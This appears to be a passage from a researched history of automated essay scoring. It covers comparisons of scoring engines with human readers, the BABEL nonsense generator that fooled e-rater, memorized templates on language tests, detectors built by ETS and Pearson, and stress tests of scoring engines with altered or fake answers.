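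On four of the questions, scorers gave credit only for understanding a text. One asked what obstacles builders faced in trying to let airships dock at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed eight, including flammable gases and violent winds. Perelman had taken his only programming class in 1967, but he was fairly confident he could write a program to score such answers by counting key words.

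He also objected that the study measured people and machines differently. It compared the two human readers with each other but compared each engine with a "resolved" score that the states derived from the readers' scores. The states did this in different ways, as the table shows. The last two columns give quadratic weighted kappa.

| Essay set | Source of the resolved score | Two readers | Median engine and resolved score |
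|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both readers, added | .73 | .78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First reader only | .80 | .70 |
| 2, conventions | First reader only | .76 | .66 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | .77 | .72 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | .85 | .76 |
| 5 | Higher of the two | .74 | .81 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | .74 | .76 |
| 7 | Both readers, added | .72 | .77 |
| 8 | Both readers, usually added | .61 | .68 |

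Taking the higher of the two readers' scores helps an engine that has learned to round up. Suppose an essay deserves 3.4 and each reader is equally likely to give it a 3 or a 4. The two readers will agree half the time. But the higher of their scores will be a 4 three times out of four, so an engine that always answers 4 will match it 75 percent of the time. The table only partly supports this objection, since the engines did worse than the readers on sets 3 and 4 despite the advantage.

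Adding the readers' scores also helps the engines, because some of the readers' random errors cancel out. If an engine correlates r with each reader, and the readers correlate ρ with each other and have the same spread of scores, then

correlation with the sum = 2r / √(2 + 2ρ).

On sets 1 and 7, the median engine correlated .80 and .78 with the combined score. By this formula, it would have correlated about .74 and .72 with a single reader. The readers correlated .73 and .72 with each other, so on these sets the median engine agreed with a reader about as well as a second reader did.

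Perelman's own comparisons have a similar flaw. He noted that readers matched each other exactly on 64 percent of the essays in set 1, while the best engine matched the resolved score on 47 percent. But the readers used a scale from 1 to 6, while the engines had to predict a score from 2 to 12, which is harder to match exactly.

Set 2 offers the fairest comparison, because the second reader and the engines all had to match the first reader. The second reader did better than every engine on both exact agreement and kappa. Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance for any set, and Shermis later said the major vendors had ruled out such tests as a condition of taking part.

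The engines came close to human readers in scoring ordinary answers to some questions and fell clearly short on others. The study provides no evidence about gaming, because the students had written for human readers.

### Random text from a grammar

Supporters of automated scoring had long argued that expert writers could fool the engines but students could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman explains that he decided to try a computer as the author, since it was less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he worked with three undergraduates: Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Milo Beckman of Harvard, who at 14 had collected SAT essay scores from his schoolmates. They met weekly and in four weeks finished the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which they designed largely around the features that Attali and Burstein had described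 for e-rater.

A user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL returns an essay of about 500 words. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, trace its method to the Dada Engine, software that produces random text from a grammar. A grammar in this sense is a set of sentence patterns with gaps, plus lists of words that can fill each gap. One pattern that recurs in BABEL's essays looks roughly like this:

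[topic] has not, and in all likelihood never will be, [adjective], [adjective] and [adjective].

The program puts a keyword or a related word in the first gap and long, uncommon adjectives in the others. With a list of 200 adjectives, this one pattern would yield nearly eight million different sentences about a single topic. Other patterns add transitions such as "additionally" or appeals to experience such as "in my philosophy class". The program does not check whether a sentence is true or means anything.

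BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines the team could access, including e-rater and Vantage's IntelliMetric. One scoring product gave an essay about privacy 5.4 points out of 6, according to Curmudgucation's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*. The team could not test Pearson's engine. A reporter had asked Pearson to give Perelman access in 2012, but a vice president refused because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

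ETS had previously given Perelman access to e-rater. By his account, it later insisted on the right to review anything he wrote about the engine and to make him remove all mention of ETS and its product. He refused these terms and instead paid to use ETS's practice site for the GRE.

### Thirty-eight essays on the GRE practice site

The site, ScoreItNow, offered the two GRE writing tasks, one asking for an argument about an issue and the other for a critique of someone else's argument. E-rater scored the answers from 1 to 6. It accepted up to 1,000 words, so for most submissions Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. He received 38 scores, 19 for each task.

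| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621 to 946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| All | 38 | 4 | 18 | 16 |

Sixteen of the essays got the highest score, and all but two of those had between 950 and 999 words. One of them contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The site's automatic comments on BABEL's essays included praise such as "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". The site refused to score only one essay, which had 1,071 words, and displayed an advisory that it was too long to score accurately.

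The longer essays also had more paragraphs, so these figures do not separate the effect of length from that of e-rater's organization feature. But they do show that e-rater could give its top score on both tasks to meaningless text, whereas the invited writers of 2001 had written English that a reader could follow.

No human read these practice essays, unlike those on the real GRE. By 2020, ETS was telling test takers that it averaged the human and machine scores if they closely agreed. If they did not, a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, so a 6 from e-rater would not have helped a BABEL essay.

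This procedure protects less well against small gains, such as an extra half point for padding, because the two scores may still be close enough to average. Perelman complained that e-rater supplied half the final score. That is true only when e-rater agrees with the human reader, but modest gaming would go unnoticed in those same cases.

### Australia's national writing test

The arguments over the 2012 study and BABEL soon reached Australia, where officials wanted to use machine scoring for children's essays. Australian pupils in years 3, 5, 7 and 9 take the national NAPLAN tests, which produce about 900,000 pieces of writing a year. *Fact file* (2017) describes a plan for a computer to mark the essays for the first time in 2018, with teachers also marking them as a backup. If trials went well, computers would do most of the marking within a few years, and schools would get results in three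 weeks instead of three months.

ACARA, the authority that runs the tests, had evidence that its chosen engine agreed with human markers. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, describes a study of 6,466 pieces of writing, which markers scored on ten criteria, including audience, ideas, cohesion and spelling. The typical correlation between total scores was .85 for the engine and a human marker, and .86 for two human markers. The researchers also set limits for how far the engine could differ from human markers on each criterion, and it stayed within them in 115 of 120 comparisons.

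However, the engine's ratings on the ten criteria were more alike than the human ratings. Lazendic and colleagues found this understandable, since the engine calculated all ten from the same measured features. But schools used the separate ratings to decide what to teach. If a rating for ideas depends largely on features that also determine the rating for vocabulary, a teacher learns less from having both. A pupil who improves one of those features may also get credit on several criteria. In a separate study, Lazendic and colleagues tested the engine against attempts to exploit its weaknesses and reported that it was resilient.

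Perelman wrote in *Reports and media coverage* that the New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed the plan, had asked him to respond to ACARA's earlier research. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), he used BABEL as his most "theatrical" example of gaming, but said the greater danger was that teachers would teach whatever the machine rewarded. Persuasive devices were one of the ten NAPLAN criteria, but he quoted a 2010 statement by developers at ETS and Pearson that their systems were not good at assessing the logic of an argument.

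Perelman also found that ACARA had exaggerated the 2012 American results. ACARA wrote in its 2015 report that every engine in that study had agreed with human markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other. Perelman checked the weakest engine, which ACARA had also tested, and found that it did worse than the human markers in 34 of 36 comparisons. The union had commissioned his report, but anyone could check this point against the published figures.

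In December 2017 Australia's education ministers decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing, and they announced the decision the following month. A statement quoted in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018) left room for a change of policy after further research. News reports such as iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* attributed the decision to objections from teachers' groups, and the University of Sydney (2022) later described the plan as politically unpopular. It is unclear how much BABEL influenced the ministers. Their decision is weak evidence about the NAPLAN scoring engine itself, which nobody had publicly shown to fail as e-rater had.

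### A detector for BABEL essays

Cahill and colleagues at ETS mentioned the Australian dispute in their 2018 response to BABEL. They ran the generator on a much larger scale than Perelman had, producing at least 1,000 essays for each of 100 questions. The questions came from five writing tasks in a graduate admission test, a test for future teachers and a test of English proficiency. The researchers reported a total of 106,239 essays, though the figures for the five tasks add up to 109,211.

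The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or 5 and raised no advisory for any of them. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammar gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks, including many more 3s. Scores barely changed on the teachers' test. Perelman pointed out that they did not change at all on the fifth task, which asked test takers to compare two sources, and that nearly every essay still got a 5. This was the only task for which the new version also measured how well a writer used source material.

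Cahill and colleagues then compared BABEL's essays with a sample of real essays that had similar e-rater scores, so that the comparison would not simply separate high scores from low ones. For each feature, they calculated a statistic that is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution of values and 1 when their values do not overlap.

| What the feature measured | Separation across the five tasks |
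|---|---|
| Rarity of vocabulary | 1.00 |
| Overall grammaticality | .97 to 1.00 |
| Word length | .97 to .99 |
| Organization | .39 to .77 |
| Coherence between parts | .22 to .88 |
| Mechanics, such as spelling | .21 to .37 |

BABEL's essays used rarer words than the real ones, with no overlap between the two groups on any task. The new coherence feature separated the groups much less well, even though a human reader would notice the lack of coherence first.

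The researchers used e-rater's features to sort essays into groups with a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and takes their most common answer. They trained it on 165,070 essays and tested it on 41,260 others, and it made no mistakes.

They also ran the classifier on 434,656 real essays from the same five tasks, and it wrongly flagged 90, or only about 1 in 4,800. The figure of 76 in their abstract is for just one of the tasks. Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 essays impossible to score, given 31 a score of 1, and given the other a 2. In a high-stakes test, a flag would send the essay to another human reader, so these errors would do little harm.

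The flagged essay that the researchers printed as an example, which answers a question about invasive flatworms, may have begun as an ordinary answer that someone ran through a thesaurus or rewriting software and then typed from memory, with many misspellings. It has "characteristic predators" where most writers would put "natural predators", and it says that some methods "do not fill in as takes after", which looks like a word-by-word substitution for "do not work as follows". One essay is not enough to confirm this, but it suggests that real test takers may sometimes produce strange text mechanically.

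### Why easily detected nonsense scored well

E-rater had all the information needed to recognize BABEL's essays, but its scoring formula, unlike the classifier, only added up weighted features. It did not check whether any student had ever written an essay with such values, or whether the values made sense together. Cahill and colleagues gave this as a possible explanation for the high scores.

An invented formula with three features shows the difference:

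score = 3.5 + 0.4L + 0.3R + 0.3W.

L is the essay's length, R is the rarity of its words and W is their average length, each measured in standard deviations above the average for real essays.

| Essay | L | R | W | Score | Resembles real essays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Strong student | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Generated nonsense | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 5.8 | No |
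| Average student who pads and memorizes rare words | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.35 | Yes |

The nonsense essay gets 1.2 points for vocabulary alone, because the formula adds as many points for the fourth standard deviation of word rarity as for the first. Real essays with somewhat rarer words tended to get higher human scores. But no student in the data had written entirely in words like "pulverous", so the data could not show whether the pattern continued that far. A classifier that compares the same values with those of real essays can identify the nonsense at once.

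E-rater's weakness at finding errors may also have helped BABEL's essays. They contain obvious mistakes, such as the invented verb "enlightenmented". Perelman cited research showing that Criterion, which uses e-rater, found only about a quarter of preposition errors and 40 percent of errors with articles such as "a" and "the".

Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure closer to meaning. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, called a vector, which other researchers had derived from 100 billion words of news text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The measure was

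cohesion = average similarity between the vectors of every pair of content words in the essay.

BABEL's essays averaged between .092 and .096 on the five tasks, compared with .103 to .135 for real essays. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive real ones. The two groups overlapped much more on the task with two sources, so a cutoff there would either miss many BABEL essays or flag many real ones.

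This measure is more general than the classifier because it could detect nonsense from other generators, but it does not test whether sentences make sense. It compares every pair of words regardless of order, so shuffling the words in a good essay would not change its measured cohesion. As a next step, the researchers proposed checking whether each verb fits its subject and object, which might detect a sentence saying that gravity catalyzes brains.

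### Whether the detector fixed the fault

Cahill and colleagues argued that students were unlikely to write like BABEL in a test, and that in high-stakes tests human readers already dealt with essays that e-rater badly overrated. They recommended the detector as a further precaution and suggested that it give a score of 0 on practice sites, where no human reader was available. ETS obtained a patent on the method in December 2023 (*Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, 2023).

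Perelman agreed that no student could use BABEL in an examination room, so he called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He and his students had built the generator to show that e-rater ignored meaning. A filter that recognized BABEL's output did not change how e-rater scored other essays, and Perelman thought its main purpose was public relations. He noted that the new version of e-rater still gave many of the flagged essays high scores. He expected that those scores would have been higher if the researchers had doubled the length of the essays, as he had.

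The detector solves a problem on practice sites, where a user could otherwise get a 6 and praise for gibberish. But Perelman is right that it leaves the incentives in place. The padded essay in the table above scores .85 points higher than the average student's essay, and all its values are within the normal range, so a detector trained on extreme cases would probably miss it. Cahill and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that essays with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to identify, and that developers needed features that captured more of what makes writing good.

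They also doubted that a smaller amount of nonsense would work as well against e-rater. Nearly every sentence in Perelman's BABEL essays consists of rare words and stock phrases, so his results are little evidence of what happens when a student adds ten memorized words to an honest essay. ETS's own experiment with replacing words had found only modest gains, though it changed no more than 5 percent of the words in each essay.

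Perelman thought that coaching companies already knew how to exploit e-rater and that students who could not afford them would be at a disadvantage. ETS told GRE candidates that scoring emphasized critical thinking over grammar, and described e-rater only as identifying features "related to writing proficiency". A student who believed this might spend the half hour for each essay on the argument, while a coached student might spend it on length and vocabulary. Perelman gave no figures for how many points such coaching added.

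## Memorized templates in admission and language tests, 2012 to 2026

Students cannot use BABEL in an examination room, but they can memorize several paragraphs beforehand. Memorizing a whole essay helps only if the question is predictable, and large tests have too many possible questions to predict. A template is a memorized essay with gaps that the writer fills with words from the question, so it can be used even when the question is unexpected. Like the five-paragraph essay, it fixes the order of the parts, but it also supplies most of the sentences.

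In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) print a template they found online, which has about 225 fixed words and four gaps. It opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap for the topic. The rest includes claims that the topic brings "numerous other benefits in various fields" and teaches perseverance, and it ends with the conclusion that the topic's benefits are "too great to ignore". A writer who puts three words in each gap supplies about 5 percent of the essay, so essays on homework and wind power would be nearly identical.

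| Criterion | What the template supplies | What the scorer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "conspicuous", "preponderant", "efficacy" | Whether the writer could use these words anywhere else |
| Transitions | "however", "besides", "hence" | Whether the writer can tell how two ideas are related |
| Sentence variety | "not only" followed by "but also", and inverted word order | Whether the writer can build such a sentence |
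| Few errors | Long stretches of mostly correct grammar | How many errors the writer makes without help |

This template contains mistakes, including "such an essential attributes", but it could still make a weak writer look accurate. Suppose a student who makes an error in every tenth word adds 50 words to it. The student's five errors and the template's two make seven in 275 words, or about 2.5 per 100. An engine that divides errors by length would record about a quarter of the student's real error rate.

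A teacher who writes the blog TOEFL Resources describes a more flexible method for the TOEFL, ETS's English test for university applicants. Students memorize five or six topic sentences that fit most questions, such as one saying that the internet, country life or modern diets "can improve our overall physical condition". They follow this with a memorized remark about the value of good health. The teacher estimates that a student who does this in both body paragraphs will have 15 or 20 percent of the essay in perfect English, and must write the rest unaided.

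### Machine scores for essays from mainland China

ETS researchers compared e-rater's scores with human scores for different groups of GRE test takers in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012). For most countries, the averages were very close. For test takers from mainland China, however, e-rater's average on essays about general issues was 3.74 and the human average was 3.29, according to a summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014). The gap was 0.60 standard deviations.

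The researchers suggested coaching as one possible explanation for the gap. Schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorize large chunks of generic, grammatical text. A human reader might notice that such a passage was slightly off topic and mark the essay down, while e-rater would credit its grammar and structure. The gap was smaller on the GRE's other task, a critique of someone else's argument. The researchers took this as support for the coaching explanation, since generic text should be harder to fit into a critique.

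They also pointed to Taiwan, where test takers share a language with those in mainland China but showed no comparable gap. This makes the writers' first language an unlikely cause. The comparison does not establish that memorization was the cause, because teachers in the two places may also train students to write differently.

ETS looked for causes in a follow-up study of essays from 2009 and 2010, *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014). The table gives some of its results for the issue task.

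| Location of test center | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | e-rater minus human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

The essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, but e-rater rated them higher for organization and vocabulary. Expert readers rescored some of the essays on which e-rater and the original reader had disagreed most. Ramineni and colleagues concluded that e-rater was too lenient on errors, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content.

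Differences between e-rater and human scores may also have an explanation that doesn't require memorization. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a human might give an essay with errors in every sentence no more than a 3. In e-rater's scoring, length and organization could make up for the errors, even if every word was the student's own. The two explanations overlap because memorized paragraphs also make essays longer.

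In the 2018 report, raters found stock text throughout the essays from China, "particularly for argument", according to a passage quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*. The 2012 study had predicted less stock text on the argument task. If the raters were right, the smaller gap on that task is no longer evidence for memorization.

A direct test would compare essays of equal length with different amounts of memorized text, or delete the memorized passages and have people and the engine score the rest. Ramineni and Williamson said they aimed to propose hypotheses about the cause. Memorized text probably contributed to the gap, but how much is unknown.

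Memorization would not explain the small difference in the other direction that the 2012 study found for African American test takers, whose critiques averaged 3.1 from e-rater and about 3.3 from human readers.

### Shell language

ETS researchers use the word "shell" for language that organizes an argument without adding to it. In the invented sentence "One cannot deny that rents have fallen", the first four words are shell and the rest is a claim. *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse*, by Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, describes a program to separate the two using a set of rules and a statistical model of word sequences.

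Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays, checked its results against the judgment of two scoring experts, and then used it to choose essays for rescoring. If shell had inflated the original scores, essays full of it should have lost more points than others when experts rescored them. The researchers found no sign of this, although the rescored essays got lower scores in general, which suggests that the original scoring was lenient.

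This result is reassuring about human readers, who determined GRE scores at the time, but is little evidence about e-rater. The raters in the 2018 report said they were trained to treat shell neutrally and look for ideas beyond it. They thought some test takers used shell cleverly to structure their own ideas better. E-rater had no such training, and the report warned that the program "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell.

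A shell detector cannot prove that a student memorized anything, because good writers also use phrases like "one cannot deny that". A template can include memorized claims as well as connecting phrases. A program has to identify a template by recognizing its particular text.

### Pearson's template detector

Samant and colleagues built such a program for the Pearson Test of English (PTE), whose scores can affect university admission, jobs and residency. They called the task AuDITR, for the automated detection of inauthentic, templated responses. Their data included 319 essays that experts had labeled as having little or no templating, some, or a lot. They used three labels because many test takers had started from a template and added a good deal of their own writing.

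Even experts found the labeling difficult. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays and only two labels, pairs of readers agreed on 77 percent of essays, with a kappa of .45. Readers tended to give a writer the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw a template. They recognized it only after seeing nearly the same words several times, and by then they had already passed earlier copies. The readers at Brooklyn College in 1983 had likewise noticed the repeated adverbs because they saw a whole batch of papers.

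The program compares short runs of words in an essay with a list of known templates and with the question. It accepts near matches, so a small change in wording does not hide the source. It also splits templates into smaller pieces, which lets it recognize an essay assembled from several of them. It then calculates six numbers, including

authentic share = words matching neither a template nor the question / all words.

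If a student filled the gaps in the online template only with phrases from the question, the authentic share would be close to zero. A random forest uses the six numbers to classify the essay as heavily templated or not. Samant and colleagues avoided training a language model directly on the essays, because it might learn the templates in the sample and miss new ones. With their design, Pearson can add a template to the list without retraining the program.

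They trained the program on 213 essays and tested it on the other 106. Experts had labeled 55 of the test essays as heavily templated. The program flagged 32 of these, for a recall of 58 percent. It flagged none of the other 51, so all its flags were correct (100 percent precision).

A perfect record on 51 essays is limited evidence of safety, because a program that wrongly flagged 5 percent of such essays would still have about a 7 percent chance of making no mistakes. Pearson also checked the program on a larger stream of recent answers and had people review some of the flagged ones before choosing a setting for live use.

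That setting is the minimum confidence at which the program flags an essay. The invented figures below are for 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them heavily templated.

| Threshold | Templated essays caught | Templated essays missed | Other essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 580 | 420 | 45 | 7% |
| Loose | 800 | 200 | 270 | 25% |

Moving to the loose threshold catches 220 more templates and wrongly flags 225 more test takers. Pearson preferred a strict threshold. This is reasonable when a wrong flag could lose someone a university place, but many people who use templates still benefit from them.

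The detection rate fell steadily after the first version of the detector went into use. Recent answers and social media showed that test takers had switched to new templates. Influencers were telling them that the "algorithm had changed". Each new version caught more essays for a while, until the advice changed again. Pearson withheld the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much templating remains.

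Some of the new advice was good. Samant and colleagues found more videos telling test takers to answer the question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and check their grammar. A student who follows this advice has to write some English, which the test is supposed to measure.

### Stock phrases that learners are supposed to know

Learning a language includes learning set phrases, so scorers have to decide which memorized language deserves credit. The ETS researchers Xi, Mollaun and Davis tried to define this distinction for spoken answers in a chapter described in TOEFL Resources' *My Final Word on Templated Responses*. Their recommendations also make sense for essays.

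| What the test taker has prepared | How raters should treat it |
|---|---|
| Set expressions | Score on merit, unless they match a known template |
| General connectors, such as "in conclusion" | Score on merit |
| A sentence frame for the task, with gaps for the content | Score on merit |
| A generic answer or heavily rehearsed content | Score only the spontaneous parts |
| An answer nearly identical to a known source | Give a zero |

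These rules are hard to apply because raters usually cannot see where a phrase came from. ETS tried giving raters examples of memorized answers, but the raters became overly sensitive to memorized language and worked too slowly. A rule that allows a frame with gaps also sets no limit on the frame's length. The online template is such a frame, but hardly anyone would want to credit the test taker with all 225 of its words.

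Matching software has its own fairness problem because it catches text that many people share. The teacher at TOEFL Resources notes that wealthy students can pay for a private template that appears nowhere online. A poorer student who learns a free one from a video is more likely to get caught. Language models can now write a private template for almost anyone, which narrows this advantage but makes matching less effective. These templates may also score well with automated engines, since ETS's *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* reports that e-rater scored AI-generated essays higher than human raters did.

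The harm from wrongly flagging a response depends on the penalty. Lowering a score to the level of the student's own sentences does limited harm. But ETS can cancel TOEFL scores and ban people from the test, and its *TOEFL iBT Frequently Asked Questions* says test takers cannot appeal most cancellations. Pearson's experts often disagreed about templates, so similarity alone is a weak basis for such severe penalties.

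### Who scores the essays in 2026

In August 2025, Pearson brought people back into the scoring of essays in PTE Academic, the version of its test for university applicants. Software still scores every answer, but a person now also marks the content of seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. If the person and the software disagree, a second person decides, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. Pearson (2025) said the change would help "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses". The human markers check only content, so a template may still earn credit from the software for its vocabulary and grammar. The change does not apply to PTE Core and PTE Home, two other versions of the test.

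ETS has moved the TOEFL in the other direction. Under its earlier rules, at least one person and e-rater scored each essay, and ETS averaged the scores unless they differed by 1.5 points or more on a five-point scale. A template that gained one extra point from e-rater could therefore raise the essay's score by half a point without reaching that limit. For the version introduced in January 2026, the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring by AI engines "as well as human scoring". People score answers that the engine has difficulty with and review a random sample of the rest. The manual does not make clear whether a person reads every essay, but software alone probably scores many, since another ETS document, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring Weird*, says that AI "manages most of the scoring".

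Manna and colleagues report a correlation of .86 between the engine's writing scores and the average of two human raters, compared with .85 between the raters. As in the 2012 comparison of nine engines, combining the raters' scores raises the engine's correlation, which would be about .83 with a single rater. The engine still relies on proxies that a template can supply. For an email task, it uses the number of sentences as one sign of developed content and hedging words as a sign of politeness. A memorized opening such as "I was wondering if you might possibly" contains several hedges, though a polite person might also start an email that way.

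ETS tells TOEFL candidates that a template can help with the general structure of an answer, but that using memorized passages breaks the rules. It uses software to look for text that resembles outside sources or other people's answers. This guidance is stricter in tone than what one teacher heard from ETS representatives in 2019. According to the teacher's paraphrase in TOEFL Resources' *QA from the TOEFL Propell Workshop April 2019*, ETS never penalized templates but treated memorized explanations and personal examples as plagiarism.

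On the GRE, at least one person still reads each essay. When ETS published its studies of the gap between e-rater and human scores for mainland China, it stressed that the effect on test takers was small because it never averaged the two scores. It later began averaging them when they agreed closely, as Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?* also describes. ETS has had software to find similar essays since at least 2009, and it may cancel the writing score of anyone whose text is "substantially similar" to other test takers' essays, according to the policy reproduced in *Analytical Writing* on KMF, a Chinese test preparation site. The teacher at TOEFL Resources reports that ETS also licensed e-rater to KMF, which let students there find out cheaply what the engine rewarded.

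The Duolingo English Test has a rule on templates similar to the TOEFL's. The preparation company Arno explains in *Can I use templates on the Duolingo English Test?* that Duolingo bans memorized responses, but that a plan for what each sentence should do is acceptable. In Texas, people check only some of the machine-scored essays in the state reading tests. Even when they read an essay, they could miss a template made of ordinary school phrases, because a reader who saw only one copy might take it for the student's own work.

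## Testing scoring engines with altered answers, 2014 to 2026

Pearson found out about new templates from recent answers and social media, after test takers had begun to use them. Higgins and Heilman argued in 2014 that before test makers put an engine into use, they should measure how easily people could game it. Their method is to take real answers, alter all of them in the same way, and see how much the scores change. Researchers have since used versions of this method on neural networks and large language models.

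### The altered-answer method

Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, a patent that ETS applied for in 2014. The engine first scores a set of real answers to one question. A program then applies a trick to every answer, for example by pasting in a second copy of the text, and the engine scores the altered answers. The result is called the score lift:

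score lift = average of (score of altered answer − score of original answer).

The method compares each answer's scores before and after the change, so differences between writers do not distort the result. But the average gain can understate how much a trick helps weak writers, because answers with top scores cannot rise. Suppose an engine scores four answers 0, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale that stops at 2, and a trick adds a point to every answer below the maximum. The new scores are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the average gain is 0.75, while weak writers, who have the most reason to use the trick, gain a full point.

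ETS's 2001 test of e-rater depended on invited writers and human readers. The altered-answer method needs neither, so it can cover thousands of answers. But without human readers, researchers have to assume the trick does not make an answer better. That assumption is safe for a pasted copy but less safe for a new word, which might improve a sentence or ruin it. The method also tests only the tricks researchers think of. Cahill and colleagues described defending an engine as an iterative process, because new strategies keep emerging.

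### Three tricks on three engines

Higgins and Bejar's team tried three tricks, alone and in combination.

| Trick | Amounts tried | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole answer | 0, 1 or 2 extra copies | The engine may reward length |
| Adding words from the question | 0, 15 or 30 words | Such words are likely to be on topic |
| Adding words from an academic word list | 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 30 words | They suggest a sophisticated vocabulary |

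These amounts give 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of each answer, including the original. For each question, the researchers looked for the combination with the highest average lift. A coach with access to a practice site might find the same combination by trial and error. The number of versions grows quickly as more tricks are added, so the patent describes shortcuts. For instance, if adding a fourth copy of the answer lowers the score, the program does not try a fifth.

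The patent identifies the three engines only as JZ, LT and XC. They are probably open-source programs from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public contest in scoring short answers, since Higgins and Heilman used programs from that contest in their demonstration and both sets of results cover ten questions.

JZ was the easiest engine to game. On four of the ten questions, the best combination of tricks raised its scores by more than a point on average. If the questions are numbered as they were in the contest, all four were scored from 0 to 2, so the average gain was more than half the scale. Adding two extra copies alone raised JZ's scores by an average of .18 points and had less effect on the other two engines. Adding random words from the question raised scores on all three. These results may not hold for essays, because the contest's engines scored short answers for their content.

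Higgins and colleagues suggested using the results to repair an engine. A test maker could flag answers whose length was more than four standard deviations from the average, or give them low scores. Such a limit would catch only extreme padding. If answers average 50 words with a standard deviation of 25, the limit is 150 words, and a student could paste in two more copies of a 50-word answer without exceeding it.

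### How many rare words make a fair test

The effect of a trick can depend on how heavily it is used, as a dispute over e-rater's vocabulary features showed. In 2014 Bejar and colleagues replaced some words in essays with longer, less common ones and found only a modest gain in scores. Perelman replied that they had changed just 5 percent of the words, or 10 in a 200-word essay.

Rounding can make replacing a small share of an essay's words look less effective than it is. In a hypothetical example, suppose that replacing 5 percent of the words raises an essay's score by 0.1 before the engine rounds it to a whole number. If unrounded scores are spread evenly, about 10 percent of the essays will gain a full point and the rest will show no change. In an engine that simply adds up weighted features, replacing 20 percent of the words would raise the unrounded score by 0.4, and about 40 percent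 of the essays would gain a point. Researchers should therefore report how the gain grows with the share of words replaced.

Five percent is a reasonable guess at what a student could manage by swapping words under time pressure, but it is far too low for a student who has memorized most of a template. Perelman also expected coached students to add words, using pairs such as "undoubtedly and indubitably", which make the essay longer as well as its vocabulary rarer. A test that only replaces words leaves out the effect of added length, so it is better for studying vocabulary but worse for predicting what coaching would achieve.

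Neither this experiment nor BABEL tests intermediate amounts of word replacement. Better evidence would come from essays with 10, 20 or 40 percent of their words replaced, scored by both human readers and e-rater. Readers might notice misused words at a much lower percentage than the one at which e-rater's scores stop rising.

### Shuffled words and random letters

Older engines relied on features that developers chose, such as average word length. Neural networks learn their own features from scored answers, which often improves their agreement with human scorers but makes it harder to know what they reward. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* by training one engine of each kind on the ten questions from the short-answer contest. One question asked students how pandas in China resemble koalas in Australia and how both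 differ from pythons.

The researchers then wrote programs to produce 25,000 fake answers that deserved no credit. Some were random letters or random words. Others were strings of words taken from real student answers, or lists of nouns such as "panda eat bamboo koala", which included the verb "eat" by mistake. They made others by shuffling the words of correct answers. They also used GPT-2, an early language model, to continue the first few words of a student's answer with fluent text that was unlikely to be correct.

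| Engine | Agreement with human scores on real answers (kappa) | Fake answers given a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-chosen features | .67 | about 77% |
| Neural network | .77 | 53% |

The engine that agreed better with human scorers also gave credit to more of the fakes, nearly half of them. A test maker who chose between the engines by agreement alone would have picked that one. Both engines were more likely to accept fakes made from students' vocabulary than fakes made from general English.

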